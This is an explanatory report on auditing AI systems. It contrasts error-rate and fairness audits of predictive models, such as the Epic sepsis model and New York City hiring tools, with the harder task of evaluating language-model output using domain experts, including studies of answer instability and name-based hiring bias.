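# Auditing generative AI with domain experts: how evaluating language models differs from evaluating predictive models

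## What is an AI audit, and how is one done on a predictive model?

An AI audit is a systematic, documented check of an AI system against stated criteria, done to give other people a result they can rely on. A hospital may want one before it starts using software that predicts which patients will fall ill. New York City requires one before an employer lets software score job applicants. Systems like these output a number or a category, and auditors can often check them by comparing the output with what happened. Systems that write text are harder to check because a request for a summary or advice usually has many acceptable answers. Auditors of those systems rely on people who know the field, such as clinicians, lawyers, journalists and archivists. Most of the vocabulary for both kinds of audit comes from audits of predictive systems, which are older.

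The definition of an AI audit comes from management auditing. ISO 19011, an international guideline, defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for gathering evidence and evaluating it objectively to determine how far the object of the audit meets the criteria. *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence is Safe and Trustworthy* (Di Campli San Vito, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) adopts this definition for AI. Under this definition, an audit needs criteria as much as it needs evidence. Someone who is impressed by a chatbot after an afternoon of using it has gathered a kind of evidence, but without a stated criterion, nobody else can tell what that impression shows about the chatbot.

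*Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the auditing trade, sorts audits by how independent the auditor is of the company being audited. A company's own staff carry out first-party audits, contractors carry out second-party audits, and third-party auditors have no contract with the company. Staff can see the code and the training data but seldom publish what they find, while outsiders publish but often have to work with whatever data they can get. The labels can also be misused. The candidate-screening company pymetrics funded a study of its own product, which several of its employees co-wrote, and drew an open letter of protest for marketing the result as a third-party audit. The trade was still small at the time of the survey. Of 152 respondents from organisations in or near the field, only 56 had ever taken part in an audit.

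A predictive model outputs a class, a score or a probability. One example is SPARRA (Scottish Patients at Risk of Readmission and Admission), which NHS Scotland uses to estimate how likely a person is to need emergency hospital admission within the next year. A generative model produces open-ended content such as text, images or code. Large language models, which chatbots are built on, are generative models that mainly produce text.

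This report also distinguishes four roles people can have around a system. A domain expert has professional knowledge of the field in which the system is used, but need not know how AI works. For SPARRA, a general practitioner would be a domain expert. An AI specialist, such as the data scientist who fitted the model, knows the software but may know little about medicine. A lay user uses a system without professional knowledge of its field, like someone who asks a chatbot about a rash. A decision subject is the person the decision is about. For SPARRA, this is the patient, who may never see the score. One person can have several of these roles, since doctors are also patients, but auditors learn different things from people in each role.

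Audits also differ in what they examine. *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024) separates three layers. A governance audit examines the procedures, lines of responsibility and quality management of the organisation that builds a system. A model audit examines the model's capabilities and limits after initial training, before anyone adapts it to a particular use. An application audit examines the intended function of a product that runs on the model, and the product's effects over time. The layers overlap. For example, a governance audit covers the choice of training data, and a model audit shows the effects of that choice. When one organisation builds a predictive model for one purpose, the model and the application are nearly the same thing, which is partly why such a model is easy to audit.

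### From the outcome to the error rates

Suppose a hospital has a model that warns nurses which ward patients are about to deteriorate. The auditor first has to define "deteriorate" as something that appears in patient records, such as a transfer to intensive care or a death within 24 hours. Any such definition misses some patients. Under this one, a patient who got much worse but recovered on the ward doesn't count as having deteriorated, so if the model raised the alarm about that patient, the audit records a false alarm.

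Next the auditor needs a reference label for each past patient, which is the recorded outcome or agreed answer to compare with the model's output. Labels can come from hospital records, billing codes or physicians who read the charts. Physicians give the best labels but cost the most, so large audits nearly always use records.

The test must use held-out data, meaning records from patients who were not in the training data. A model can fit chance patterns in its training data and so perform better on those patients than on any others. Testing on held-out patients from the same hospital guards against this, but it can't show whether the model works at another hospital with sicker patients or different record-keeping. For that, an auditor needs external validation, which is a test on data from somewhere else. The auditor also should not count a warning as a success if it arrives after the doctor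 has acted.

Now the counting can begin. Take 1,000 patients, of whom 100 deteriorate. The model flags 150 patients, and 60 of those do deteriorate.

| | Deteriorated | Did not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags (60 of 100, or 60%). Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag (810 of 900, or 90%). Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who are true cases (60 of 150, or 40%). Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who are non-cases (810 of 850, or about 95%).

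Overall accuracy is a poor measure of the model's performance. The model is right about 870 patients in 1,000, or 87%, while a rule that never flags anybody would be right about 900. The negative predictive value also makes the model look better than it is, since 90% of all patients were already safe.

The positive predictive value also depends on how common the outcome is. If *p* is the share of patients who deteriorate, then

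positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

With *p* at 10%, this gives the 40% above. If the same model were used in a hospital where only 2% of patients deteriorate, and its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, about 11% of its flags would be correct. Nurses there would respond to about eight false alarms for every real one.

All of these figures are calculated at one threshold, the score above which the model raises a flag. To describe a model across all thresholds, auditors use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC or AUROC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

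Calibration measures whether a model's scores are accurate as probabilities. If a model gives 200 patients a 20% risk of deterioration, about 40 of them should deteriorate. A model that reports a 20% risk when the true risk is 5% can still rank every patient in the right order, so its AUC is unaffected, but a doctor who takes the number at face value will overestimate the risk.

### Comparing groups and setting the threshold

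A model's average performance can hide the fact that it works for some people and fails others. If the 100 patients who deteriorated were split into two groups of 50, and the model caught 35 in group A and 25 in group B, its sensitivity would be 70% for group A and 50% for group B, meaning it would miss half of the group B patients who deteriorated.

With 50 cases in each group, chance could account for part of that gap. A standard 95% confidence interval for the 20-percentage-point difference runs from about 1 to 39 points. The auditor can be fairly sure a gap exists but has little idea how large it is. Groups with few cases are the hardest to audit, and they are often the ones people worry about.

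An auditor can also compare how often each group is flagged. If each group has 500 patients and the model flags 85 in group A and 65 in group B, the flagging rates are 17% and 13%. The impact ratio divides a group's rate by the highest group's rate, so group B's ratio is 13/17, or 0.76. A ratio of 1 means the rates are equal. The measure comes from employment law, where the "flag" is an interview invitation or a job offer. In this example, the flags are correct about equally often, 41% of the time in group A (35 of 85) and 38% in group B (25 of 65), so an auditor who compared only those percentages would find almost no disparity.

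*Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* defines three of these tests. Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive predictions, equal opportunity requires equal sensitivity, and equalized odds requires both equal sensitivity and equal rates of false alarms. A model generally cannot pass every test at once. Suppose a model has 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity in each of two groups, so that equalized odds holds exactly. If 20% of the first group and 5% of the second deteriorate, then by the formula above, 60% of the flags are correct in the first group and 24% in the second. This gap results from the difference in how often the outcome occurs, not from a mistake. The auditor therefore has to choose a test and justify the choice.

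The hospital also needs a reason for its choice of threshold. If it lowers the threshold until the model flags 300 patients, the model might catch 80 of the 100 instead of 60. The extra 150 checks would find only 20 more patients, while the original 150 found 60. Whether that is worth it depends on how much work a check takes, how much harm comes from missing a patient, and how long nurses will keep responding to alarms that are mostly false. Clinicians can judge these things, which can't be determined from the data.

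### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a large American vendor of electronic health records, built a model to predict sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the model, using roughly 38,500 hospitalisations at their own centre between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these hospitalisations, or 7%.

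According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, the model's AUC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At the threshold the hospital used, the model raised alerts on 18% of hospitalised patients but missed two-thirds of sepsis cases (sensitivity 33%, specificity 83%, positive predictive value 12%). Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model caught only 183 whom clinicians had failed to treat promptly, and those are the patients a hospital buys such a model to find.

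In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh attributes the large difference between the two sets of figures to how sepsis was labelled. Epic took its cases from billing codes, which hospitals and departments apply differently, and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. In effect, the model learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one that Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention use, and dropped the scores of patients for whom the alert came after a clinician had intervened. The two sides disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it starts, but Singh did not accuse Epic of miscalculating.

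Epic replied that Michigan had skipped the tuning needed before deployment and had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to flag many patients. That is a fair objection to the 12% figure, since a higher threshold reduces false alarms. But a higher threshold would also have missed more cases, and the AUC of 0.63 covers all thresholds. In another Michigan study, HealthITAnalytics reported, accuracy fell to around 53%, close to chance, when the researchers used only data from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. They suspected that some of the model's inputs reflected the clinicians' own suspicions.

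Epic has since replaced the model, though more than 100 organisations were still using the original in August 2025. The second version is trained on each hospital's own past patients and uses Sepsis-3, a consensus definition that combines suspected infection with a measured decline in organ function. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with Epic's reported results, and the new version performed better than the old one at every site. A comparison by age, sex, race and ethnicity found no major disparities beyond those explained by the groups' different rates of sepsis.

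The same study is a good argument for testing locally. To catch 60% of cases, one hospital system had to set its threshold at 14 on a 100-point scale, and another at 37. The positive predictive value at those settings ranged from 13% to 26%. The labels also still depend on what clinicians do. Wong and colleagues identified suspected infection from orders for cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody treated does not appear in the data as a case, and no error rate in the study can include that patient.

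### Hiring tools in New York City

A hiring audit under New York City's Local Law 144 needs no outcome labels. The law, passed in 2021, covers software that scores or classifies people for hiring or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced it since July 2023. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary and notified candidates. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) requires the auditor to calculate the selection rate for each sex and each category of race and ethnicity, then divide each rate by that of the most selected category to get the impact ratio.

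Some tools score people without selecting anyone. According to JD Supra's summary, an early draft of the rules would have required auditors to compare the average score of each category. The final rules instead use a scoring rate, which is the share of people in a category who score above the median of the whole sample. According to National Law Review, the published summary must also state how many applicants were in each category and how many the auditor left out because their race or sex was unknown. Readers can use these counts to see when a reassuring ratio is based on only a few people.

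This audit is easy to repeat and check, but its scope is narrow. A tool that picked candidates by lottery would have an impact ratio close to 1 in any large sample. Testing whether a tool selects people who can do the job, or whether it turns away good candidates more often in one group than another, would require a record of how applicants performed, which no employer has for the people it rejected. Local Law 144 also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a figure below four-fifths and still comply, even though US federal guidelines on employee selection treat that as a sign of adverse impact.

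Critics pointed out gaps in New York City's Local Law 144 early on. In DCWP's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools*, the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, objected that the law defined the impact ratio but not the procedures that would make an audit adequate. *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* (Mufson, Moss and Lamm, 2023) notes that the definition of a covered tool appears to let an employer skip the audit if the tool's output doesn't weigh heavily enough in the decision. The New York State Comptroller examined the law's enforcement in December 2025 and found it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations where the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's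 *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

### When the label is the fault

An audit with plenty of data, the right comparisons and accurate calculations can still clear a harmful model if the label measures the wrong thing. The best-known example is from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), in which Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a commercial risk score. American health systems apply scores of this type to some 200 million people a year to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses extra nursing attention and appointments. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of risk entered the programme automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th.

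The researchers had data that outside auditors rarely get: the algorithm's scores, its inputs, the quantity it had to predict, and later health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. They tested whether the scores were calibrated between the two groups. They defined the absence of bias as the same average outcome *Y* for White patients (*W*) and Black patients (*B*) with the same risk score *R*, or *E*[*Y* | *R*, *W*] = *E*[*Y* | *R*, *B*]. They chose this test over other fairness measures because it was closest to how hospitals used the score.

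The result of the audit depended on which outcome was used for *Y*. The algorithm predicted health care costs, and it treated Black and White patients much alike when *Y* was cost. But when the researchers used health instead, they found that Black patients at the 97th percentile had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same score (4.8 conditions against 3.8). Black patients have less access to care, so less money is spent on them than on equally ill White patients, and a model that predicts spending ranks them as healthier than they are. The researchers estimated that removing the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

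Statisticians call this label bias, and ordinary checks can miss it. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional evaluation of validity would have accepted cost as a reliable, well-measured quantity and approved the model. The argument is persuasive about cost, because the records were accurate and the model predicted them well. Finding the fault required asking whether patients who cost little also need little care.

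### What experts and other non-specialists do

Answering that question requires knowing how patients get care, or fail to, and a doctor or a patient may know more about this than the person who fitted the model. People without AI expertise mostly contribute at this early point in a predictive audit. They say which outcome matters, object when the label does not match it, and identify how a wrong score could hurt someone.

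Experts seldom judge a predictive model's outputs one by one. Huyen's *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* gives the example of fraud detection. Instead of reviewing every prediction a model makes, fraud analysts can label a set of transactions once as fraudulent or honest, which takes less work. Auditors can then compare any number of models against the stored labels. Because the labels record the experts' judgement, an auditor can test next month's version of the model without calling them back. Sometimes the labelling is automatic too. In the second sepsis study, Wong and colleagues used a computer to apply the Sepsis-3 definition to 227,091 encounters, though they acknowledged that such rules fall short of the standard, which is review by physicians.

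The Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies project (PHAWM) is examining how well non-specialists do the early work. The University of Glasgow leads it, with six other British universities and 25 partner organisations, including Public Health Scotland. It started in May 2024 and is due to run for 47 months. It aims to build tools and methods that let domain experts, regulators, users and decision subjects audit AI systems themselves. Its predictive strand covers health models and media content (search results and hate speech detection). Its generative strand covers Wikipedia articles that editors write with AI, and descriptions of historical collections. For the collections, the project has run workshops with people from the cultural heritage field.

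The project's first workshops used SPARRA as their case study. Di Campli San Vito and colleagues picked 12 people out of 96 volunteers, aged 20 to 74, giving priority to under-represented and marginalised groups. The participants were members of the public, so the exercise tested decision subjects more than domain experts; the team planned to bring in general practitioners later. The group met for three two-hour sessions between October and December 2024. Of the 12 participants, 10 returned for the second session and 9 for the third.

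In the first session, participants worked out whom the scores would affect and how, and the facilitators condensed the negative effects into seven harms. In the second, participants rated each harm for likelihood and impact and tried to devise a way to measure it. They named harms fairly easily, though not always precisely. Most of the harms received similar ratings, but one stood out as the most important: inaccurate scores for patients with little access to resources, which could delay their diagnoses. This harm closely resembles the fault that Obermeyer and colleagues had found, and participants identified it in an afternoon's discussion, without any data.

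Participants had more trouble working out how to measure this harm. They wanted to use income or employment status to identify patients with low access, but SPARRA does not use that information and the underlying data do not record it. They proposed simple measures, such as checking that the average score is the same for patients with low access and for everyone else. That check would not detect the harm. If poorer patients are sicker, accurate scores should be higher for them, so equal averages would be a warning sign. A sound test would compare scores with later admissions within each group, but it would still miss people who needed a hospital bed and never got one. Participants spent a long time on this part and asked for worked examples and definitions. In the third session, on the design of an auditing tool, they also wanted to be able to set the threshold at which a system passes.

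A larger follow-up study, *Empowering Stakeholders with Participatory Auditing of Predictive AI* (Di Campli San Vito, Fringi, Johnston and colleagues, 2026), had similar findings. Its 17 participants, who included patient representatives, teachers and parents, examined SPARRA and a prototype that helps psychologists assess the bond between a child and its carers. They named impacts missing from existing catalogues of AI harms and needed help with measurement. The University of Glasgow's *New research could empower non-experts to help create trustworthy AI applications* (2026) adds that step-by-step prompts and examples of past metrics made measurement less daunting. The participants also disliked having to pass or fail each aspect of a system. They asked for a third verdict for impacts that fit neither, and wanted audits to record benefits as well as harms. Neither set of workshops had a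 comparison group of AI specialists or clinicians working on the same task, so it is unclear how many of these harms a conventional audit would have found.

The project has begun to turn these lessons into a procedure. In *Creating an Effective Methodology for End-User Engagement in AI Auditing*, O'Hara, Fringi and Simpson present it as a clickable diagram that leads an auditor from one decision to the next. They replace the word "harm" with "event", which can be good or bad and has a likelihood, a size and a way of being measured. The diagram branches according to how much of the system's workings the auditor can see and whether the system is predictive or generative. They separate predictive from generative systems because, in their view, bias in a risk score and misinformation in text call for different strategies and criteria. The diagram is a prototype, and the team has yet to test it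 across different fields.

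## Why do those methods not carry over to generated text?

An auditor can calculate a predictive model's error rates because records or physicians supply an answer to compare with each output. Suppose someone who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks a chatbot what to take for a sore knee. Ibuprofen, a common painkiller, raises the risk of serious bleeding when combined with warfarin. No record contains the correct reply to this person. A good reply might suggest paracetamol, recommend a call to a pharmacist, or start with a question about other illnesses, and each of these could be worded in thousands of ways.

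### What changes when the output is text

Doctors who summarise the same patient record write different summaries, and several may be equally good. In *Clinical Text Summarization*, physicians compared language models' summaries with those of medical experts. According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting such studies, the models' summaries were comparable in 45% of cases and better in 36%. An auditor who treated the experts' summaries as reference labels would have counted every difference from them as an error, including those that made a summary better.

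The range of inputs is open too. A model that predicts hospital admissions receives the same fields for every patient, so an auditor can draw a random sample of past patients, but people can type anything into a chatbot. Developers often leave the range of uses open on purpose, and *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) notes that this makes it hard to define what an evaluation should measure. Before release, there are no records of use to sample from. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) points out that logs from another chatbot are only a partial substitute, because what users type depends on the system's last reply. For example, the person with the sore knee may mention warfarin only when the chatbot asks about other medicines.

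A predictive model normally gives the same patient record the same score every time. Language models choose each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, but outputs can vary even at zero. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) took 500 questions from US appeals cases that had split the judges and asked three models each question 20 times at temperature 0. Claude 3.5 named different winners in different runs on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A legal expert who read pairs of opposing answers found no unsound analysis. The answers differed in how much weight they gave the arguments. The models' answers agreed with the courts' decisions between 46% and 54% of the time, but disagreeing with the court on a question that divided the judges is weak evidence of bad legal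 reasoning.

Newer models also give different answers to the same prompt. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, Suzuki (2026) asked models whether documents about blood glucose meters met particular requirements. The test covered 14 commercial deployments (each a model accessed through a particular service), using the most repeatable settings each allowed. Each deployment received the same 70 prompts five times a day on two days, and 12 of the 14 changed at least one verdict. On one prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 returned "Satisfied" once, "Not satisfied" once and "Cannot determine" three times. The passages cited as evidence varied more than the verdicts. Through Anthropic's own service, Opus 5.5 changed its verdict within a day on 11 prompts and cited different passages within a day on 23.

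The variation also depended on which service ran the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 cited different passages from run to run on 11 prompts through Anthropic's service but on only one through Amazon's, so an audit report that gives only the model's name does not identify what the auditor tested. Suzuki's company has built a rival system that returned identical output on every run, which shows that engineers can remove the variation. But the study measured only whether answers repeat, not whether they are correct.

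Text also has several qualities, and it can do well on one and worse on another. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, raters scored notes from 1 to 5 on six criteria. The model's notes came close to the physicians' on completeness (4.00 against 4.16) but fell further behind on readability (4.00 against 4.64) and patient safety (4.06 against 4.50). Averaging the six scores would give 4.1 for the model and 4.6 for the physicians, but it would also give a clumsy sentence the same weight as a risk to a patient. Someone who knows emergency medicine has to decide whether they are equally important. Automatic measures don't replace that judgment, because different measures track different qualities. In *Clinical Text Summarization*, a measure of shared word sequences tracked physicians' preferences on completeness best, while measures of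 shared meaning and medical concepts did better on correctness.

Omissions are harder to count in text than in predictions. When the Epic model missed a sepsis case, the patient's record showed that the patient had sepsis. A chatbot could answer the warfarin question with only the correct dose of ibuprofen, which would be accurate but dangerous. The auditor would notice the omission only if they knew what the answer should have included. Omissions can also be more common than hallucinations (unsupported or invented content). In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, which tested advice on treating strokes, models working alone had an omission rate of 38.5% and a hallucination rate of 33.6%. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* counted inaccuracies, hallucinations and omissions separately, and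 found that different types of error may appear in different parts of a summary, which matters to a doctor who has time to check only some of it.

Finally, one language model can serve many purposes. Claude Haiku 4.5 assessed medical device files in Suzuki's test, and in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) had it choose job applicants to interview. An auditor would learn little about one task from a good result on the other, so each application of a language model needs its own audit.

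### The contrast as a formula

In a predictive audit, *x* is a case, *f*(*x*) is the model's output and *y* is the label. A loss function ℓ gives the cost of each mismatch, for example 0 for a correct classification and 1 for a wrong one. The auditor wants to know the expected loss over all the cases the model will meet:

expected loss = E[ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*)].

In supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, the average loss on held-out cases estimates the error over the whole population. *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models* (2026) calls this error the "gold-standard metric" of supervised learning and notes that generative models have no equivalent.

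In a generative audit, *x* is a prompt and *o* is one of the outputs the model might produce for it. There is no *y*. The auditor estimates

expected score = E[*s*(*x*, *o*)],

where the average runs over the prompts people send and over the outputs the model might give to each. The score *s* depends on the criteria and on the judge who applies them. If a pharmacist replaces a layperson as judge, or the criteria start to penalise omissions, the expected score can change while the model stays the same. "The chatbot scored 80%" is therefore an incomplete result until the auditor adds by which criteria, in whose judgement and on which prompts.

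Because outputs vary, the auditor has to decide how many to collect for each prompt. With *n* prompts and *k* outputs per prompt, the variance of the average score is

*a*/*n* + *b*/(*nk*).

Here *a* measures how much prompts differ from one another in their average score, and *b* measures how much the scores of different outputs to the same prompt vary. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the same split. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and *a* and *b* are both 0.10, about what a pass-or-fail test could give if the model passed 72% of the time. The standard error is the square root of the variance:

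| Prompts (*n*) | Outputs per prompt (*k*) | Outputs to judge | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.5 points |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 3.5 points |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 3.2 points |

Two hundred prompts with one output each give a more precise average than 100 prompts with five outputs each. If an expert needs ten minutes to judge each output, the work also takes 33 hours instead of 83. Even an unlimited number of outputs from the same 100 prompts could not bring the standard error below 3.2 points, because repeated sampling shrinks only the second term.

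Repeats are still useful for finding unstable answers. If a chatbot gives the dangerous reply to the warfarin question one time in five, an auditor has a 20% chance of seeing it in one output and a 67% chance of seeing it at least once in five. An auditor who mainly wants an average should add new prompts, and one who is looking for rare failures on critical prompts should sample those prompts repeatedly.

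Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to avoid the problem, unless the aim is to study the model at that setting. On a true-or-false question, a model that is right 60% of the time at the normal setting could become right every time at zero, and one that is right 40% of the time could become wrong every time. Variation between outputs for the same prompt becomes variation between prompts, which repeated sampling can't reduce. In Miller's example, this triples the minimum variance of the scores. The result would also describe a version of the system that its users may never use.

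### From "safe medication advice" to a number

The formula can be used only once the score *s* is defined, and deciding what *s* should measure is much of the work. Wallach and colleagues adapt a four-level framework from political science, which has long had to measure contested ideas such as democracy.

The top level is the background concept, which covers everything people might mean by a term. A pharmacist who hears "safe medication advice" may think of doses and interactions. A doctor may worry about advice that delays a diagnosis by relieving a symptom, and a patient may care whether the instructions make sense in the middle of the night.

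The next level is the systematized concept, a single explicit definition. An auditor might limit the audit to adults who ask about over-the-counter painkillers. Advice would then be safe if following it would not exceed the maximum dose or combine drugs that are dangerous together, and if it tells the person to seek help when the symptoms described call for it. This level also includes indicators, which are the specific things to look for, and a rule for combining them. Here, each part of the definition would have one indicator, and a reply would have to pass all three rather than reach a points total, because a correct dose does not make up for a missed interaction.

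The third level is the measurement instruments used to apply the definition: instructions for the pharmacists who read the replies, examples and counterexamples, a list of interactions, and a scoring form. The last level is the individual measurements. For example, a reply that recommends ibuprofen at the right dose to the person on warfarin passes on dose but fails on interactions, so it fails overall.

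Four processes connect the levels. Systematization narrows the background concept to a definition, operationalization turns the definition into instruments, and application uses the instruments on a sample of outputs. In interrogation, auditors check whether the measurements are valid, and may return to any earlier level. A pharmacist might point out that no indicator covers kidney disease, which makes ibuprofen risky for another reason. If scores rise whenever a reply contains "ask your doctor", the instrument may be measuring caution instead of safety. Auditors should also consider the effects of acting on the measurement, since training a chatbot to raise this score might make it send everybody to a doctor.

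Wallach and colleagues argue that developers of language models often go straight from the background concept to the instrument, without first writing down a precise definition. Their examples include StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotypes in language models. Both relied on crowdworkers who had only a general definition, so each worker had to decide whether, for example, a true generalisation about a group was a stereotype. Writing the definition down as a separate step also lets more people take part. A pharmacist who cannot follow the scoring code can still object to a definition that ignores kidney disease.

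### Kind or degree

A sceptic could accept all of this and still argue that generative models don't need a different sort of audit, because predictive labels are contested too, as the sepsis and health care cost labels showed. Wallach and colleagues agree that their framework also suits other machine-learning systems, though they find it most useful for generative ones. They add that a label can be in common use without anyone having observed it directly or validated it.

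People have also rated text for a long time. Schools grade essays, and in 1966 a US government committee on machine translation published an experiment in which raters scored translations for how intelligible and faithful they were. The statistical methods are not new either. Miller takes the recommended methods from other sciences, including a correction for questions that come in groups. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was three times the uncorrected one. Ignoring the grouping would be just as wrong in a study of hospital patients.

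The formulas also support the sceptic's view. If a model gives one output for each input, and the score is 1 when that output matches a label and 0 otherwise, the expected score is the accuracy of a predictive model. Predictive audits are then a special case of generative ones, in which someone has already decided the criteria and recorded the judgements.

This account of what measurement involves is convincing, but it leaves out how the work is organised. Auditors can reuse stored labels, such as those from fraud analysts, for every new model, but a pharmacist's verdict on one reply covers only that reply and perhaps near copies of it. The next version of the chatbot will produce new text, and the same version may do so tomorrow. Experts can finish their work before a predictive audit begins, but they have to take part in a generative audit every time someone repeats it. The difference may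 be one of degree in theory, but it determines how much an audit costs, how often anyone can afford one and how far its result depends on the people who did the judging.

### The older methods return in hiring

Hiring is a good test of the sceptic's view, because language models can now score job applicants, and some questions about those scores need no expert reader. New York City's impact ratio, for example, can be calculated directly from the scores. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) calculated it for 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, whom GPT-3.5 had rated from 1 to 5. If only a 5 counted as selection, Black and Hispanic applicants had higher selection rates than White applicants. If a 4 was enough, White applicants had the higher rate, and at 3 the groups were nearly equal. Some of these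 differences were too imprecise to rely on. The ratios also could not show whether the model was biased or the groups differed in qualifications, which are hard to measure.

A correspondence experiment avoids the second problem. Researchers create applications that are identical except for a name or another signal of race or gender, and check whether they receive the same treatment. Economists have used the method on human employers for decades. It needs no reference label, because researchers only compare the answers with each other. Gaebler and colleagues made eight versions of each teacher's application and had eight models score them. The models generally scored women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than White ones.

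Gao and colleagues ran a larger experiment of this kind on 14 models from eight companies. They created four pairs of applicants for each of about 6,000 real US job postings, for a total of 24,024 pairs. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. They prompted each model, at temperature 0, to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a phone interview. They measured the gap as the percentage of "yes" answers for White names minus the percentage for Black names.

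GPT-3.5, the oldest model and the only one from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points. It gave the two applicants different answers in 1,396 pairs and favoured the White name in 953 of them. For comparison, a large field experiment on American employers had found a gap of 1.6 points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, while most later models favoured women.

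The experiment is strong evidence about these models in this task. The researchers also describe a reversal between generations of models, but that conclusion is less secure because they tested only one model from before the reversal. Realistic detail might also change the size of the gaps. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work in which adding realistic context to the task produced gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates.

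A name swap can't detect every way group membership affects a decision. If software deleted the names before the applications reached the model, the two applications in each pair would be identical and the gap would be zero. Yet Gaebler and colleagues found that models could still infer race and gender accurately from applications without names or pronouns. *Beyond the Name* (2026) examines the same problem with constructed résumés for Australian jobs, but cautions that a model's ability to infer someone's background does not prove that the background affects hiring.

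The largest omission in these audits is the text the model writes. Gao and colleagues limited each model to a one-word answer. Gaebler and colleagues asked for a written summary of every candidate but based their main analysis on the overall rating. An employer may well read the text, and different outputs can lead to different conclusions about bias. Keita and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five models for a salary estimate, a list of suitable jobs and a short recommendation. Every model estimated salaries 1% to 3% higher on average for the male versions. The job lists differed only slightly in the kind of work they suggested. The recommendations generally used more words for warmth and fewer for assertiveness when describing women.

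Much of that difference in wording came from the design, because the male and female résumés also contained stereotyped descriptions such as "decisive" and "empathetic". When the researchers held those descriptions constant, a male name, title and pronouns had almost no detectable effect on the recommendations. In one of the two recruiter roles, however, they still raised salary estimates in three of the four models tested, including by 1.5% in DeepSeek. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, a DeepSeek model favoured women for interviews by 2.12 points. The two studies differ in many ways, but an auditor who measured only salary estimates could reach the opposite conclusion from one who measured only interview decisions.

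In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million four-sentence summaries of applicants, changing only the name. The first three sentences reported facts from the résumé and the fourth assessed the applicant's fit for the job. The facts stayed largely the same whatever the name, but the assessments sometimes changed a great deal. When one applicant for a chief executive's job had an Asian woman's name, the summary mentioned "the ability to direct staff". With a Black man's name, the summary described the same experience as "staff management, organizational development, and fiscal accountability".

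The researchers then had language models score the applicants for fit on a ten-point scale. When GPT-4o-mini saw only the fourth sentence, no group did consistently better than another, so an audit that compared group averages would have found nothing wrong. But for 14% of applicants, changing the name moved the score by two points or more, compared with 5% when the same model read the original résumé. In most cases where the wording changed a lot with the name, it also changed a lot when the researchers ran the same name twice. Much of the apparent effect of the name may therefore be the ordinary instability of generated text, though an applicant could still lose an interview because of it. It is still unknown whether a recruiter would react to these differences in wording as the scoring models did. Nghiem and colleagues used no human judges, and they say a meaningful test would need people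 who work in hiring.

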